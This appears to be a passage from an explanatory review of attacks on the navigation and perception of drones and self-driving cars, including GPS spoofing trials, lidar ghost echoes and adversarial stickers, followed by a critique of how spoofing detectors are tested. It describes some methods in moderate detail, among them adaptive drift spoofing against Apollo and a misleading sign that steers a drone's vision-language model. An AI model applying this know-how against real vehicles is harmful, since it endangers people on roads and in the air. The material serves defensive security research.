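A cruder adversary can broadcast signals for some other place without first aligning them with the true signals. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, thought this would be enough to disrupt a commercial drone's navigation, but not to capture it seamlessly. Even a seamless attack leaves a trace, because the true signals still reach the antenna and slightly distort the alignment. Reflections from buildings cause similar distortions, so attacks are hard to detect this way.

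### The drone trial of 2012

On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, Shepard and colleagues tried the careful method at White Sands Missile Range. Their target was the University of Texas's Hornet Mini, a drone about five feet long, in the configuration the manufacturer sold. A Kalman filter combined data from its GPS receiver, altimeter, magnetometer and motion sensors. The drone hovered autonomously at about 60 feet, and the spoofer was on a hilltop about 620 metres away.

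The false signals captured the receiver at once. The experimenters then made the signals indicate a drift, and the drone moved in the opposite direction to compensate, much as the delivery drone did over the doorstep. The false offset in that example was fixed, but a captured receiver reports the position encoded in the false signals, wherever the drone actually goes. The drone's correction therefore appears to have no effect, so the drone keeps correcting until somebody changes the signals. Shepard and colleagues describe this as breaking the autopilot's feedback loop. The spoofer's operator has to replace that feedback, which requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres at all times. A safety pilot stood by to stop the drone drifting out of control.

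A second sensor can fail to help even when nobody has tampered with it. This drone relied on its altimeter for height and ignored the height that GPS reported. However, its filter used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height between altimeter readings. When the false signals indicated a climb, the predicted height was too high, and the drone dropped sharply to correct it. This happened in each of the last three demonstrations. Although the altimeter measured height independently, the software blended its readings with the false GPS data. Comparing the two could have revealed that GPS indicated a climb while the altimeter reading fell.

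UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called the trial the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone by GPS spoofing. The experimenters had only short-term control. They judged that making a drone crash was easy but steering it precisely was hard, because the attacker would also have to model the drone's control behaviour and estimate its intended path.

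### The yacht trial of 2013

The next year the team experimented on the 65-metre yacht *White Rose of Drachs* as it sailed from Monaco to Rhodes. According to UT Austin, two graduate students stood on the upper deck about 30 miles off the Italian coast and aimed a spoofer at the ship's two GPS antennas. The false signals slowly overpowered the real ones, and no alarm sounded. When the displayed position drifted off the planned track, the crew corrected the course, and each correction took the ship further off that track.

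Accounts differ on whether the people aboard could notice the ship turning. iTnews' *Students hijack luxury yacht with GPS spoofing* reported that the electronic chart showed a straight line while the wake showed a pronounced curve, and quoted Humphreys as saying everyone could feel the ship turn. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* reported that the course changes were too subtle for the captain and crew to notice, even though they knew about the experiment. The two accounts may describe different manoeuvres. Neither shows what an unsuspecting crew would have noticed. The spoofer was on board, so the experimenters did not have to follow the ship or measure its position from a distance.

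Bhatti and Humphreys explain why a ship's other instruments offer little protection against a patient adversary. Between position fixes, a navigator can estimate the ship's position from the compass and the speed through the water. This estimate always differs somewhat from the GPS position because wind and currents push the ship. Navigators normally attribute the difference to them, so an adversary can disguise a false drift as a current. Half a knot of false current would put the ship more than 900 metres off after an hour. Comparing radar echoes from buoys and the coastline with the chart would help much more, but many crews do not trust this comparison because tides, coarse charts and ordinary radar errors often cause large mismatches even on a normal day. A backup GPS unit would not help, since the same false signals capture both units.

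People can also overlook clear evidence that a navigation system is wrong. In 1995 a cable came loose from the GPS antenna of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty*, and the GPS unit switched to extrapolating the ship's position. The crew kept trusting the display while the error grew to 31 kilometres. They misidentified one buoy, disregarded the absence of another and ran aground near Nantucket. Equipment makers later made the loss of a GPS signal more obvious on the bridge, but that change doesn't reveal spoofing, because a spoofed receiver still has a signal.

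### When combining sensors helps, and when it fails

A self-driving car needs to know its position to within centimetres, so its software usually combines GPS with other sensors. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) examines how well this combination protects Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo estimates its position using GPS, motion sensors and a lidar whose scans it matches against a detailed map. Its reported accuracy is about five centimetres. An adversary would have to shift the estimated position sideways by about 0.9 metres to send the car off a local road, and by about 2.4 metres to put it in the oncoming lane.

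The filter gives each reading a weight that depends on two variances, $P$ for its own current estimate and $R$ for the reading:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

Suppose the estimate is off by $d$ and a false GPS reading is off by $\delta$. In a simplified, one-dimensional version of the derivation by Shen and colleagues, the two kinds of reading change the error as follows:

$$\text{false GPS: } d \to d + K_G(\delta - d), \qquad \text{correct lidar: } d \to (1-K_L)\,d$$

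Apollo receives five lidar readings for every GPS reading. If each lidar reading removes half the remaining error from a false GPS reading, 3% of the error is left when the next false GPS reading arrives. If the lidar matching is uncertain and each lidar reading removes only 5% of the remaining error, 77% is left, and the next false GPS reading adds to it.

Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging series of false readings in each ten-second stretch of a drive. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, even the worst series shifted the position estimate by less than eight centimetres. In a recording of a real drive, the shift stayed below the 0.9 metres needed to leave the road in about three quarters of the stretches, but exceeded two metres in 14% of them.

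In those bad stretches the error grew exponentially because a safety feature began to help the adversary. The software discards readings that lie too far from its estimate, about two standard deviations in one dimension. Once the false GPS readings had pulled the estimate far enough off, the correct lidar readings failed this test, and the software followed GPS alone. Shen and colleagues call this a "take-over effect", although the adversary never directly controls the car. It tended to occur when the filter or the lidar matching was already uncertain, which ordinary noise alone can cause.

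An adversary in a following car cannot observe this uncertainty directly but can see how the target responds, so the attack starts with a small constant offset. If the target drifts towards the lane line, the filter is probably giving GPS unusual weight, and the adversary then increases the offset rapidly. Shen and colleagues tested the attack on six recorded drives, starting it at every possible moment. Within two minutes, it took the car off the road from at least 97% of the starting points in every recording, and into the wrong lane from at least 91.3%. It needed about half a minute on average. On the Apollo recording, random false positions took the car off the road in 3.7% of cases and into the wrong lane in 0.2%.

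Shen and colleagues got the high success rates by trying every attack setting on each recording and keeping the best one. Settings chosen from other drives succeeded 84% and 81% of the time. Because a car in a recording can't react to an attack, they assumed the real car would stray as far as the estimate did, in the opposite direction. When they calculated the steering response on one recording and fed it back into the software, the success rates barely changed. In a simulator, the complete Apollo system drove into a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The researchers did not try the attack on a real car, citing the cost and the legal restrictions on spoofing.

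The attack would probably be harder on a real road, mainly because the adversary has to place the false position accurately. Shen and colleagues assumed random errors of about six centimetres, and tripling these lowered the success rates to 84% and 74%. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, GNSS spoofing is often accurate only to within metres. A steady error of a metre might hinder the attack less than a fluctuating one, but the experiments tested only fluctuating errors that were much smaller.

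Many cars already carry a camera that could expose this attack. Software that finds lane markings in the camera image would detect the car leaving its lane, regardless of the position filter's output. Shen and colleagues found that Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate the camera at the time, perhaps because lane detection gives the car's position within the lane and not on the map. A consistency check based on lane detection would have to allow for intended lane changes and worn markings.

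### From a false echo to an emergency stop

An adversary can also falsify what the vehicle detects around it. A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. An adversary can aim another laser at the sensor so that a false echo arrives at a chosen moment. An echo that arrives ten billionths of a second early makes an object appear 1.5 metres closer. With enough false echoes, experimenters have made lidars detect vehicles that weren't there. They have also masked echoes from a real object so that it disappeared from the data.

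Zhang and colleagues trace the consequences with a System Error Propagation Graph. Each node is a physical attack, an error inside the system or a physical consequence. Each arrow between two nodes has a condition that must hold for the first to cause the second. The nodes also have ratings, such as how precisely the adversary controls the error, how many frames in a row it lasts and how close to the vehicle it appears.

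The graph has two routes for a ghost vehicle. In the direct route, false echoes lead to a false detection just ahead, which leads to hard braking. This works only if the ghost appears close, where ghosts are hardest to create. A real car nearby returns a dense cloud of points, while the adversary's laser can add only a limited number of points within a narrow angle. Creating a ghost closer than five metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

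The longer route starts with a moving ghost at medium range. If the ghost persists over enough frames, the tracking software registers it as a moving vehicle and the prediction software extrapolates its path. If that path will soon cross the car's own, the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision. Zhang and colleagues consider this route more feasible because existing equipment can sustain a ghost for several frames. Both routes depend on how the software combines its sensor data. If it does not give the lidar more weight than the camera, the empty road in the camera image may cancel the ghost.

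The graphs help organise arguments but can't replace a trial. Two experts drew each one by hand and settled their differences by discussion. Fifteen outside specialists then checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. On each point of accuracy, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty.

Newer lidars make ghost objects harder to produce. Some vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an adversary who cannot predict the next pulse produces scattered points instead of a fake car. Others give their pulses a fingerprint and discard echoes without it. An attack that worked on an older sensor is therefore weak evidence about a current vehicle. Newer sensors do not guarantee protection, however, and Zhang and colleagues note that stronger spoofers have since attacked them too. Experimenters have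 also hidden objects from a lidar without using a laser, by means of reflective surfaces and specially shaped 3D-printed objects.

### Stickers, signs and distance

Attacks on cameras usually exploit the learned detector, as the tape on the stop sign did in the experiments Danks cited. In more elaborate attacks, the adversary calculates which changes to an image would most alter the detector's output and prints the resulting pattern as a sticker or poster. A projector can also cast such a pattern in short bursts, which helps to evade anomaly-detection software. A printed pattern cannot change as the vehicle approaches, so designers optimise it for many distances, angles and lighting conditions. Zhang and colleagues add the condition that, for attacks on signs, the vehicle has no map data. A car whose map records a stop sign could still stop if its camera missed it.

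*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of military uses by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examines, among other questions, how well such patterns work outdoors. The researchers attached printed patterns to a Jeep, placed others along its route and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They gave themselves complete knowledge of the three detectors, which is the best case for an adversary. Digitally inserted patterns cut detection to nearly zero, but the printed ones stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. The researchers estimated that a pattern might have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances of military surveillance.

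They also calculated that a pattern which worked in 99% of video frames would still let the detector identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That is correct as an average, but neighbouring frames look similar, so the detections would probably cluster, with longer gaps between clusters.

The attacks' success depended less on whether the attacker knew the model than on distance. In a computer experiment with small images and a simple classifier, an attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data cut it to 18%. The RAND researchers also simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, which lowered a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on such images brought it back to 56%. The reflectors stayed the same after the retraining, so the experiment did not test the detector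 against an attacker who adapts.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US military applications than academic research implies, and that other ways of hiding are often cheaper and more effective. This is only limited reassurance for road traffic, because their experiments tested hiding objects but not creating decoys. A car also gets within a few metres of a stop sign, where a sticker fills far more of the image than the patterns on the Jeep did from the air.

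### Sound aimed at motion sensors

The motion sensors that keep a drone level contain tiny moving parts with a natural frequency of vibration. Sound near that frequency shakes them, and the sensor reports movement that isn't there. A second review with the SoK label, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explains the hardware weaknesses behind this. One of them arises when a circuit samples a vibration too slowly. If the vibration has frequency $f$ and the circuit takes $f_s$ samples a second, the recorded data contain the false frequency

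$$f_a = |f - k f_s|$$

where $k$ is the whole number nearest to $f/f_s$. With 1,000 samples a second, for instance, a vibration of 5,001 cycles a second appears as one cycle a second. A flight controller would receive what could be a slow rocking of the drone, and would correct for it.

Experimenters have used sound to produce false readings of acceleration and rotation. However, Zhang and colleagues consider the method hard to use outside the laboratory, because the source has to be close and precisely aligned, and background noise, the sensor's mounting and its shielding can spoil the effect. Some flight controllers also carry several motion sensors with different natural frequencies, so a single tone does not affect them all equally. Xiao and colleagues caution that neither feedback control nor combining sensors nor learned perception protects completely against such weaknesses.

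Sound can also disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur its images. Zhu and colleagues designed a printed pattern that caused a detector to make errors only in combination with such sound (covered in the 2025 review by Zhang and colleagues). An investigator who later ran the same detector on the pattern alone would find nothing wrong.

### Written commands to robots

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to help choose their actions. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues exploited such a model when they used a misleading sign to steer a simulated drone's emergency landing. The camera recorded the sign correctly and the model read it correctly, but the sign's words should not have determined where the drone landed. A second camera would not have exposed the attack, because it would have shown the same sign.

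This attack works only if the text is legible and in view when the robot makes its decision, and if the software lets such text influence the choice. A simulated landing cannot show how often glare, distance or movement would make a real sign unreadable. The obstacles to attacks on conventional driving software may not apply here, because Zhang and colleagues excluded systems built on such large general-purpose models from their review. A sticker meant to mislead a tracker has to work frame after frame, but a drone that queries its model only once about where to land could act on a single reading. Researchers have tested the same weakness more extensively in software agents that read hostile text.

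### Between a fooled component and a crash

Zhang and colleagues draw eight findings from the literature, and six of them are reasons why a successful attack on one component may never affect how the vehicle drives. The most basic reason is sensor fusion, because an object missing from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their review, researchers had tested only four against software that combines several sensors. An attack can still fool both sensors, because they observe the same object. Cao and colleagues built a physical object that escaped detection by camera and lidar together.

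Adversaries also lose precision outside the laboratory. Weather, lighting and sensor noise distort the error they intend to cause, and an outsider rarely knows which sensors and algorithms the target uses. Li and colleagues, for example, used GPS spoofing to distort a car's lidar data, but their method relied on the car's own lidar image, which a remote adversary is unlikely to have.

Many attacks must succeed in consecutive frames, because filters and tracking software compensate for brief errors. If an attack works in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, it works in ten consecutive frames only 35% of the time. The false object also has to appear close to the vehicle to force an immediate reaction. This makes it harder to succeed in every frame, because nearby objects contain more detail that the adversary has to get right.

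Test systems are often simpler than real ones. Lou and colleagues placed objects around a parked car so that small errors in detecting it led to a false prediction that it would move, which made the approaching vehicle brake hard. According to Zhang and colleagues, the driving system Apollo would not have made any prediction for a stationary car. Earlier attacks had exploited the learned predictor, but Apollo uses it only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. In other cases, Apollo relies mainly on lane information.

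Some errors matter only in particular situations. Missing a stop sign is dangerous if other traffic is crossing, and detecting a vehicle late matters if the gap to it is closing fast. In track and laboratory trials, researchers arrange these conditions in advance, with the adversary in range and a target that its owner has made available. Such trials therefore cannot show how often an adversary would find these conditions in ordinary traffic. A failed trial also proves little beyond its own setting, since a better-prepared adversary might succeed.

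The other two findings favour the attacker. Tracking and prediction can amplify a small detection error, as with the ghost at medium range. Errors in the vehicle's own position spread because the software uses that position to place everything else it detects. Zhang and colleagues tested both effects with a real driving dataset and open-source software. When a nearby car's label switched to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker dropped the car and its history, and the prediction for it disappeared. In the other case, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's own position led the software to predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. They altered the data directly in both cases, so an adversary would still have to produce these errors from outside the car.

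## Tests of detectors on drones and vehicles

Engineers have built detectors that examine the satellite signal, compare a vehicle's movement with a model, check its sensors against one another, or learn from recorded flights what an attack looks like. Their published scores are often well above 90%. To judge such a score, readers need to know which attacks the experimenters tried, how they separated training data from test data, and how many false alarms the detector raised.

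### Checks on the satellite signal

*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that satellite navigation signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and can reach the antenna with as little as $10^{-16}$ watts, well below the receiver's own thermal noise. An adversary can therefore overpower them easily, but a receiver can measure signal properties that it doesn't need to calculate a position.

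The simplest check is of the GPS signal's strength. A detector can raise an alarm when the power rises above its usual range, which catches a crude transmitter but may miss a careful spoofer. Another check looks for the distortion caused when true and false signals overlap. Schmidt and colleagues built a detector of this type in 2020, and *Machine Learning-Based GPS Spoofing Detection and Mitigation for UAVs* (Namagembe, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives its error rate as 0.3%. Detection would probably be harder on a city street because of signal reflections.

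With two antennas, a receiver can also check where the signals come from. A signal reaches one antenna slightly before the other, which produces a phase difference of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{2\pi d \cos\theta}{\lambda}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the antennas, $\theta$ the angle between the line joining them and the direction of the satellite, and $\lambda$ the wavelength, about 19 centimetres for the main civil GPS signal. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, a satellite at 60 degrees gives a phase difference of 90 degrees and one at right angles gives none. A single ground transmitter gives the same difference for every satellite it imitates. The detector raises an alarm if the differences agree too closely, and a slow drift in the false position does not help the adversary at all. An adversary with several transmitters in different places could defeat the check. Weight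 matters too, and Zeng and colleagues note that drones have trouble carrying large antenna arrays or running complex algorithms.

### Authenticated satellite signals

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, now offers a cryptographic check called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). Each satellite sends its navigation data $m$ with a short tag, which the system calculates with a key $K_i$ that is still secret. About half a minute later the satellite broadcasts the key, and the receiver tests whether

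$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{MAC}(K_i, m) \quad \text{and} \quad H(K_i) = K_{i-1}$$

MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose result nobody can produce without the key. $H$ is a one-way function, so anyone can calculate the previous key from the current one but nobody can work out the next. Galileo's operators digitally sign the start of the series. Once a key is public, an adversary can forge tags with it, so the receiver needs a roughly correct clock of its own to reject tags that arrive too late.

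The European Union declared the service operational in July 2025. It helps only receivers that support it, and the regular civil GPS signals have no equivalent. A receiver can detect a forgery only after the key arrives, and reception errors can corrupt a tag even when there is no attack.

The bigger limitation is that OSNMA authenticates the data but not their time of arrival, which determines the position. An adversary can pass both tests by rebroadcasting the real signals with chosen delays. OSNMA does make the attack harder, because the adversary cannot predict the tags. The careful spoofer described earlier relied on predictable data to line up its copies with the originals. Now the adversary has to receive each new piece of data before repeating it, and a receiver with a good clock may notice the lag.

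### Comparison with a model of the vehicle

A drone that tilts forward must accelerate forward unless something else pushes it. Akowuah and Kong call this a physical invariant, a property that always holds because the vehicle obeys the laws of physics. A detector can predict the next readings from the motor commands and the latest state estimate, then apply the residual tests described earlier.

*Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018) added the vehicle's control algorithm to the model. These "control invariants" describe both how the vehicle should respond to a command and which command the controller should give. The researchers added a check of these invariants to the control programs of eleven vehicles, including drones with four and six rotors and a ground rover. The check detected false sensor readings, false signals to the motors and altered control parameters, and it needed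 very little computing time. In *SAVIOR* (2020), Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues used what they call robust physical invariants in a related design, which they implemented on two popular open-source controllers for aerial and ground vehicles.

*Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection* argues that model-based detectors like these need precise modelling and adapt poorly. Suppose a delivery drone weighs four kilograms, including a one-kilogram parcel. When it drops the parcel, the thrust that had kept it level accelerates it upwards at about 3.3 metres per second squared. A detector whose model still includes the parcel would raise a false alarm at every delivery. Engineers can program that case in, but gusts, worn propellers and half-empty batteries also change the drone's response. Loosening the detector's limits to allow for them gives an adversary more room to act undetected.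 Even a perfect model could not reveal the constant offset from take-off discussed earlier.

### Agreement between sensors and over time

A false object also has to fit everything else the vehicle observes. If the lidar detects a car ahead, the camera should show one too, and the car should block the view of whatever is behind it. Between frames, it should move no faster than a car can. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks for this kind of consistency in space and time to detect spoofed sensor data while the vehicle is running.

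*That Person Moves Like A Car* applies the idea to objects that a learned detector has labelled wrongly. Its system, PercepGuard, compares each object's label with its path through the camera image and raises an alarm if the two do not match. An adversary's pattern might make the software label a car as a person, but the supposed person would still move like a car. PercepGuard also uses context such as the vehicle's own speed, because an object's path through the image depends partly on how the camera moves. Against adaptive attackers, it detected 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It cannot detect attacks that hide an object from the detector entirely, because there is then no path to check.

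Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, tested another such method on simulated attacks and in real driving, and also found it resilient to adaptive attacks. To defeat this type of check, an adversary has to control both an object's appearance and its apparent behaviour over many frames, which is more work than falsifying a label. The drawback is that ordinary traffic can also look inconsistent. For example, a person on an electric scooter moves a little like a vehicle, and a lorry can hide a car for a second.

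### Learning from 96 drone flights

Researchers can train a classifier to separate normal flights from attacked ones by giving it examples of both, without writing down the physics. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes such a study at East Texas A&M University by Iyanuoluwa Alegbeleye, Jinoh Kim and two co-authors. They used a public dataset of 96 real drone flights, 42 of them normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone a single false location, and others gave it false coordinates that changed over time.

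The researchers compared eight models that sorted short stretches of flight data into normal and abnormal. They trained some entirely on flight records. Others had already learned general patterns from large collections of data recorded over time, and the researchers used the flight records only to train a separate part that does the sorting. The pretrained models did better. One of them, Chronos, scored 97.5% when it received ten consecutive readings.

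Before training, the team set aside 22 complete flights for testing, so a model could not score well just by recognising a flight it had seen.

The score combines the share of abnormal stretches that the model catches (recall, $R$) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision, $P$). The usual formula for this is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and it doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. Suppose both shares are 97.5% and half of the test stretches are abnormal. The model then raises a false alarm in 2.5% of normal stretches. If an operator used the same model where only one stretch in 1,000 was abnormal, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

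The number of flights is also small. If the 22 flights had the same mix as the full dataset, about ten were normal. A detector that raised no false alarms in those ten could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, raise them on one normal flight in four over the long run. Cutting each flight into thousands of stretches adds little evidence, because the stretches share the same weather, aircraft and route.

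Kim said the models used no GPS-related attributes, only the drone's speed, direction and time of movement. An adversary therefore cannot falsify the inputs directly by radio. However, such a model probably detects the drone's reaction to the false position rather than the falsification itself, so it cannot detect an attack until the drone starts to react. A gust of wind might produce similar movements. The team worked with recordings and has not yet run the checks during flight.

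### How a test can flatter a detector

Other learned detectors have scored higher. Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026) reports a peak of 99.71% on the same kind of combined measure for detecting a bias in a quadrotor's sensor data. Alsarhan, Khassawneh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Layer AI Sensor System for Real-Time GPS Spoofing Detection*, claim 99.99% accuracy, while Namagembe and colleagues claim only 93.07%. These figures cannot be used to rank the detectors because each comes from a different test.

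Test results depend heavily on how researchers split the data. Suppose they randomly assign 70% of the readings in a ten-per-second recording to training and 30% to testing. A test reading then has at least one immediate neighbour in the training data 91% of the time. A drone hardly moves in a tenth of a second, so most test readings are nearly the same as readings the model was trained on. Setting aside whole flights for testing prevents this, though the test flights may still resemble the training flights more than future delivery flights will.

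Namagembe and colleagues randomly split 10,000 individual samples, half legitimate and half spoofed, into training and test sets. Each sample had 15 features, such as signal strength and Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by motion). Part of the data came from 40 hours of real reception, so the samples were not necessarily close together in time, but samples from the same session and the same spoofing equipment could still appear in both sets. The spoofed signals' Doppler shifts also clustered around specific values, which Namagembe and colleagues attribute to the limits of the equipment. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise one transmitter, and it might miss spoofed signals from a better one.

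Their false-alarm figures are inconsistent. They report 0.3 false alarms an hour for their best model, but also 393 false alarms against 4,650 correctly accepted signals, a rate of 7.8% per sample. (The counts match the 5,000 samples of each kind only if false alarms and missed attacks have been swapped, which would make the rate 7%.) At one test every ten seconds, these rates would produce 25 to 28 false alarms an hour. The drone would have to test its signal only about four times an hour to produce 0.3. The counts also add up to all 10,000 samples, although the test set should have contained 3,000.

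Alsarhan and colleagues used recordings of normal flights in which software had altered the GPS data. This method avoids the legal and safety problems of broadcasting a false signal. The drone in such a recording does not react to the false position, so the data do not show how an attack would change its flight. They also lack the traces that a false radio signal leaves in the receiver, which may make detection harder in that respect.

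One of the main inputs was the distance between two GPS position streams. In the recordings, the attack altered only one stream, which made this distance spike abruptly. A real transmitter would usually capture both receivers, as happened with the yacht's two antennas, and the distance might barely change. Even a simple classifier that separates the two classes with a single straight boundary reached 99.6% on this test. The test was evidently easy, so the extra 0.39 percentage points from a more elaborate network are weak evidence that it would detect real attacks better.

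Two other choices could have raised the score. Alsarhan and colleagues kept the timestamp as an input, and if the attacks occur at particular times in the recordings, a model can learn the schedule. They also created additional spoofed samples by interpolating between existing ones:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)x_j$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If researchers do this before separating the test data, a test sample can be a blend of two training samples. Alsarhan and colleagues cite the tiny gap between training and test accuracy as evidence against memorisation, but near-copies in the test set would produce the same tiny gap.

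Accuracy per sample also doesn't show how long a detector takes to raise its first alarm. In a five-minute attack with one test a second, a detector that misses the first ten samples and catches the rest scores 97%. A detector that misses ten samples at random gets the same score, but it would usually raise its first alarm at once. The 15-millisecond "detection latency" that Namagembe and colleagues give is the time the computer needs to classify one sample, not the delay before the first alarm.

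### Why slow drift is hard to catch

A sudden jump in a vehicle's reported position immediately conflicts with its other sensors, but a slow drift can stay within their normal errors. Suppose a car drives at 15 metres a second and an adversary moves its reported position forward by an extra 10 centimetres every second. A 1% speedometer error alone produces a discrepancy of 15 centimetres a second. After a minute, the false position is six metres off, but the distance calculated from the speedometer may be nine metres off. Waiting longer doesn't make the drift easier to detect, because both errors grow at a constant rate. Normal errors can also hide a sideways drift, since an error of half a degree in the car's heading produces a discrepancy of 13 centimetres a second.

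*Multimodal In-Vehicle Sensor Fusion for Cyber-Secured Autonomous Navigation* (Rahman, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025), a report from Clemson University and the University of Alabama, describes field experiments with this attack on a road vehicle. The experiments confirmed that slow drift could mislead the vehicle without triggering conventional alarms, even during turns.

The main detector was a neural network with a memory for earlier inputs. It used the speedometer, accelerometers and gyroscopes to predict how far the vehicle should have moved, and compared this with the movement reported by satellite navigation. It identified anomalies with 97.3% accuracy and a reportedly low false-alarm rate. A second model used gyroscope data to recognise turns, with 95.6% accuracy. If the reported path goes straight while the gyroscope registers a left turn, the contradiction is sudden and easy to detect.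 A false path that copies the real turns and shifts them gradually avoids such a sudden contradiction.

A trained network can learn a speedometer's constant error and correct for it, which leaves the adversary less error in which to hide an attack. The experimenters also had a satellite receiver with centimetre-level corrections, so they could measure small discrepancies that would be lost in the noise of a cheaper receiver. An accuracy figure for detecting slow drift means little unless the speed of the drift is also reported, because the adversary can choose a slower drift.

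Comparing accelerations has a similar weakness. *Accelerometer Aided GNSS Spoofing Detection Using Wavelet Based Time-Frequency Analysis* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, notes that earlier statistical tests of this kind have limited sensitivity. Once a drift reaches constant speed, it involves no acceleration. While the drift is speeding up, the error in a small drone's accelerometer could easily hide a false acceleration of 0.01 metres per second squared, which moves the position by 18 metres in a minute.

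Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, looked for signs that a drone was losing stability before it visibly wobbled. A program outside the autopilot reads the drone's estimated state $x_t$ and its commands, predicts the next state $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ with a simplified model, and averages the size of the error over the last $k$ steps:

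$$D_t = \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat{x}_{t+1}\rVert, \qquad SD_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=t-k+1}^{t} D_i$$

The detector raises an alarm when $SD_t$ exceeds its normal mean by 2.5 standard deviations. In normal flight the mean was 0.016 and the standard deviation was 0.006, so the limit was 0.031.

Ganiuly and colleagues tested two slow attacks on a simulated drone running the complete software of the widely used PX4 autopilot: a growing bias in the motion sensors and small irregular delays in the control software. The warning came on average 6.8 seconds before visible instability for the sensor bias and 5.1 seconds before it for the delays. When the sensor-bias warning came, the median position error was still below 12 centimetres.

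The results are promising, but the test was undemanding. None of the 20 normal runs produced a false alarm, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14% per run. A normally distributed metric would have exceeded the limit about 0.6% of the time, so the simulated flights were probably calmer than real ones. The paper's introduction describes a longer lead, with a warning after 12 seconds and a conventional detector reacting at about 40 seconds, but the results section reports only the shorter leads before visible instability.

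Neither attack involved false satellite signals. The program compares its prediction with the autopilot's estimate of the drone's state, which false signals can shift. If these signals make the estimated position drift smoothly, the drone may remain stable while flying to the wrong place.

### False alarms in a fleet of 1,000 drones

Suppose a company flies 1,000 drones for eight hours a day, and each drone tests its position every ten seconds. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test, the fleet's 2.88 million daily tests produce 2,880 false alarms, about three per drone. If a person needs five minutes to investigate each one, the work takes 240 hours a day, which requires thirty people on eight-hour shifts.

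A rate of 0.1% would be better than those of most published detectors. The table applies their rates to the same number of tests. The comparison is rough because PercepGuard checks objects in camera images, not positions, and the East Texas A&M rate, calculated above, relies on assumptions.

| Detector | False-alarm rate per test | False alarms a day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.1% | 2,880 |
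| Alsarhan and colleagues | below 0.2% | up to 5,760 |
| East Texas A&M, if half the test stretches were abnormal | 2.5% | 72,000 |
| PercepGuard | 5% | 144,000 |
| Namagembe and colleagues | 7 to 7.8% | about 202,000 to 224,000 |

The company could wait for three alarms in a row before acting, which would delay the response by 20 seconds. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about one a year for the whole fleet. But the causes of false alarms usually last longer than ten seconds. For example, a drone between tall buildings receives reflected signals until it leaves the street. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the 2,880 false alarms a day form about 1,440 runs. A quarter of these runs reach a third alarm, so the company would still respond to about 360 false alarms a day.

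To get down to one false alarm a day, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in three million tests. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 24,000 flight hours without a false alarm. A university team with 96 recorded flights could not do this, but the fleet flies enough hours in three days. An operator could run a new detector for a few weeks without acting on its alarms, and count them.

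### Attackers who know the detector

Detection rates generally fall when an adversary knows the detector and designs the attack around it. Most of the scores above come from attacks fixed in advance, so they probably overstate how well the detectors would perform against such adaptive attacks. PercepGuard and PhySense are exceptions because they were tested against adaptive attacks, though only those their designers thought of.

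Detectors that adjust themselves can introduce a weakness. Alsarhan and colleagues propose updating the decision threshold when the distance between the two GPS streams stays high for a while. This would help if the receivers had changed, but an adversary could also keep the distance high until the updated threshold no longer flagged it.

An operator who cannot protect every data source needs to know where to start. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, rank combinations of sources by how little an adversary who controls them has to reveal. For a combination $M$, they calculate

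$$\Gamma_M = \min_{u^\top b = 1} \lVert Jb \rVert$$

where $b$ is the change the adversary makes to the sources, $u$ describes how strongly each change affects the decision that depends on them, and $J$ how strongly it affects the detector's residuals, scaled by normal noise. A small $\Gamma_M$ means that the adversary can shift the decision a long way without disturbing the detector much.

Suppose a drone averages the positions from two satellite receivers, and its detector monitors the difference between them. An adversary who controls one receiver has to shift its reading by two metres to move the average by one metre. This creates a difference of two metres, so $\Gamma_M = 2$. If the adversary controls both receivers, shifting each reading by one metre moves the average just as far but leaves the difference at zero, so $\Gamma_M = 0$. The pair is therefore the first priority for added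 protection, such as a camera that matches the ground against a map.

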